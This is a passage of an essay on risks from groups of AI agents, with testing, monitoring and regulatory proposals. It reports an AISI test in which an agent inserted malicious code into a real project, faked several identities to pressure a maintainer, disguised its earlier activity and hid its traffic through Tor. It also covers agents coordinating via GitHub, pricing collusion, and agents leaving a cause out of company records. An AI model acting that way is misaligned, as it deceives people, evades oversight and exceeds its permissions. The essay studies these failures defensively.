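An agent can also fake an alliance by itself. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could break into simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how one agent, running Claude Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent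 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The maintainer saw what looked like several people agreeing. One agent was behind all of them, so their agreement was no evidence that the code was safe. Uncertain identity is therefore more dangerous than it appears from most laboratory games, because players in those games usually know how many others are playing.

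Several defenses against coalitions would fail here, because there are no private messages between members for a monitor to read and no second member who might break the agreement or confess in return for immunity. But one agent takes every step, so its operator can catch it by watching for new accounts and attempts to hide its location. AISI found the case because a general security alarm detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

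The same tests produced some real cooperation between agents. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used this material. The agents were meant to work separately, but the internet served as their shared memory, much as a shared repository did for the agents at OpenAI. An agent with unlimited actions can therefore undo the protection that a short memory or an isolated run seems to provide.

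AISI's results are hard to turn into a rate. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Those 10 were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about a fifth, and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But later agents built on what an earlier one had left, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online. Such actions should be less common in products with working filters and solvable tasks, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

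### Scenarios that failed

An experimenter's choices can prevent bad behavior as easily as they can provoke it. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* simulates a service company in which five agents run operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and risk. A medical client suffered an outage long enough to entitle it to a credit and a review. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" but left out a decision to hold back an approval. The engineering agent relied on that account, and the operations agent then relied on engineering's. By round six, the company's records no longer contained the cause, and the clock that measured the outage had wrongly stopped. All five agents had received decisive evidence in round five, but none corrected the records.

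This cascade happened without any agent forming a coalition or lying. A single agent given the same scenario didn't drift, and the author takes this as a sign that the agents were well aligned individually and failed only as a group. But the single agent also saw everything, while each of the five saw only part of the company, so dividing the information may have caused the failure, whatever the number of agents. The author's failed attempts support this explanation, because the drift disappeared when every role could see the same lasting document. Running five agents with full access to the information would separate the two causes.

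Other attempts to produce drift also failed. The models stayed cautious when the test looked like an invitation to lie about a cause, and they kept to serious evidence when it was easy to see. Some early prompts told the agents to read carefully and revise stale explanations, and the agents followed those instructions. These failures may be more useful to a company than the success, since they suggest simple ways to prevent drift.

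The successful scenario can't show how often drift occurs, because the author went looking for a setting in which it would appear and the essay doesn't count the attempts. Cahyono likewise describes two trial markets that gave no usable result because new agents didn't price competitively to begin with. We don't know how many other attempts go unpublished. Suppose researchers try 100 scenarios and find collusion in 10. If they publish nine of those 10 but only nine of the 90 without it, half of the published scenarios will show collusion, although only a tenth of all the scenarios did.

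An agent's belief that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. A model that suspects an evaluator may behave better than it would in real use, as several did in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment with secret tools, while one that takes real people for characters in an exercise may behave worse. AISI can't yet say when its agents realized that their actions were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. The maintainer was real whatever the agents believed, so an agent that mistakes real work for a game is dangerous even if it would never knowingly harm anyone. Researchers could measure the effect by running the same task with and without signs that it is a test, while keeping every action inside a closed environment.

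### What developers can test

Developers need to test groups before release, because good behavior by a single agent is weak evidence of how five agents will behave when the information is divided among them. Each test should include a single agent with the same evidence, so that developers can tell whether a failure comes from the group or from the model. Some tests should also give agents lasting memory and a realistic imitation of the internet where they can create accounts and leave messages.

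Finding rare failures takes many runs. If one group in 100 forms a harmful coalition, a developer needs about 300 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing every mixture of models is even harder. Four models can fill the four seats in Lee's market in 35 ways, and Lee tested 11 of them. A developer could start with the combinations that customers use most. It should also publish the scenarios that produced no failures, so that others can estimate how often failures occur.

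### What operators can record and limit

The most useful record for operators shows which agent read each message, file or stored memory, where that item came from, and what the agent did next. An operator can then tell whether ten agents made the same mistake independently or copied it from one source. Such a record would also have shown how the cause disappeared from the simulated company's reports. The records need protection because they may contain customers' data. They also usually don't extend beyond the company's own systems.

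Operators should also limit roles in which one agent can do unusual damage, such as the agent that controlled supplies in Nakamura and colleagues' hospital task. Before an agent stops a contractual clock, operators could require approval from a person or a second agent that has read the original evidence. The essay suggests having one agent keep the official state of the company and direct the others' work. That might prevent drift, but it would put one agent at the center of a star network, where a mistake or a lie does the most damage.

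Open internet access deserves similar caution. After the incident, AISI decided to require testers to justify it each time, to set finer limits on it, and to monitor tests while they run. An operator could also block agents from creating accounts unless a job requires it.

### Who answers for the harm?

Regulators have to decide who is responsible when the agents involved belong to different owners. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices of the three models that colluded but earned the least, because its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. In a case like this, taking only the price leader's gains would leave the other sellers with most of the profit. Taking the gains from every seller would remove that profit, but it could also punish an honest seller that had merely undercut a high price.

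Existing competition law may not reach either kind of seller. Lee notes that it generally requires an agreement, and these sellers never communicated. A new rule could target prices instead, for example by requiring owners to change any pricing agent that keeps prices well above cost. But it would be hard to tell whether high prices came from collusion, a shortage or a product's popularity.

In a cascade, agents from several companies can contribute to the same harm. Suppose one company's agent invents a security approval, a second company's agent repeats it in good faith, and a third company's agent installs the software. The first owner should answer for the lie, and the third for skipping any check its own rules required. The second may have done nothing wrong. Assigning responsibility takes records from all three companies, so regulators could require owners to keep them for a fixed period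 and hand them over after a serious incident.

They could also require platforms to know who owns each agent, even if the owner's name stays private. On Moltbook, this would have shown which accounts shared an operator. It wouldn't have exposed the invented people in the AISI case unless GitHub had checked every new account, which would burden many honest users.

These record-keeping and registration rules are proposals. AISI's changes apply only to its own tests. AISI also encourages other organizations to be cautious about outside code and to require Cyber Essentials, a British security standard, throughout their supply chains, but this advice is voluntary. Neither that advice nor competition law as Lee describes it obliges developers to test their agents in groups.
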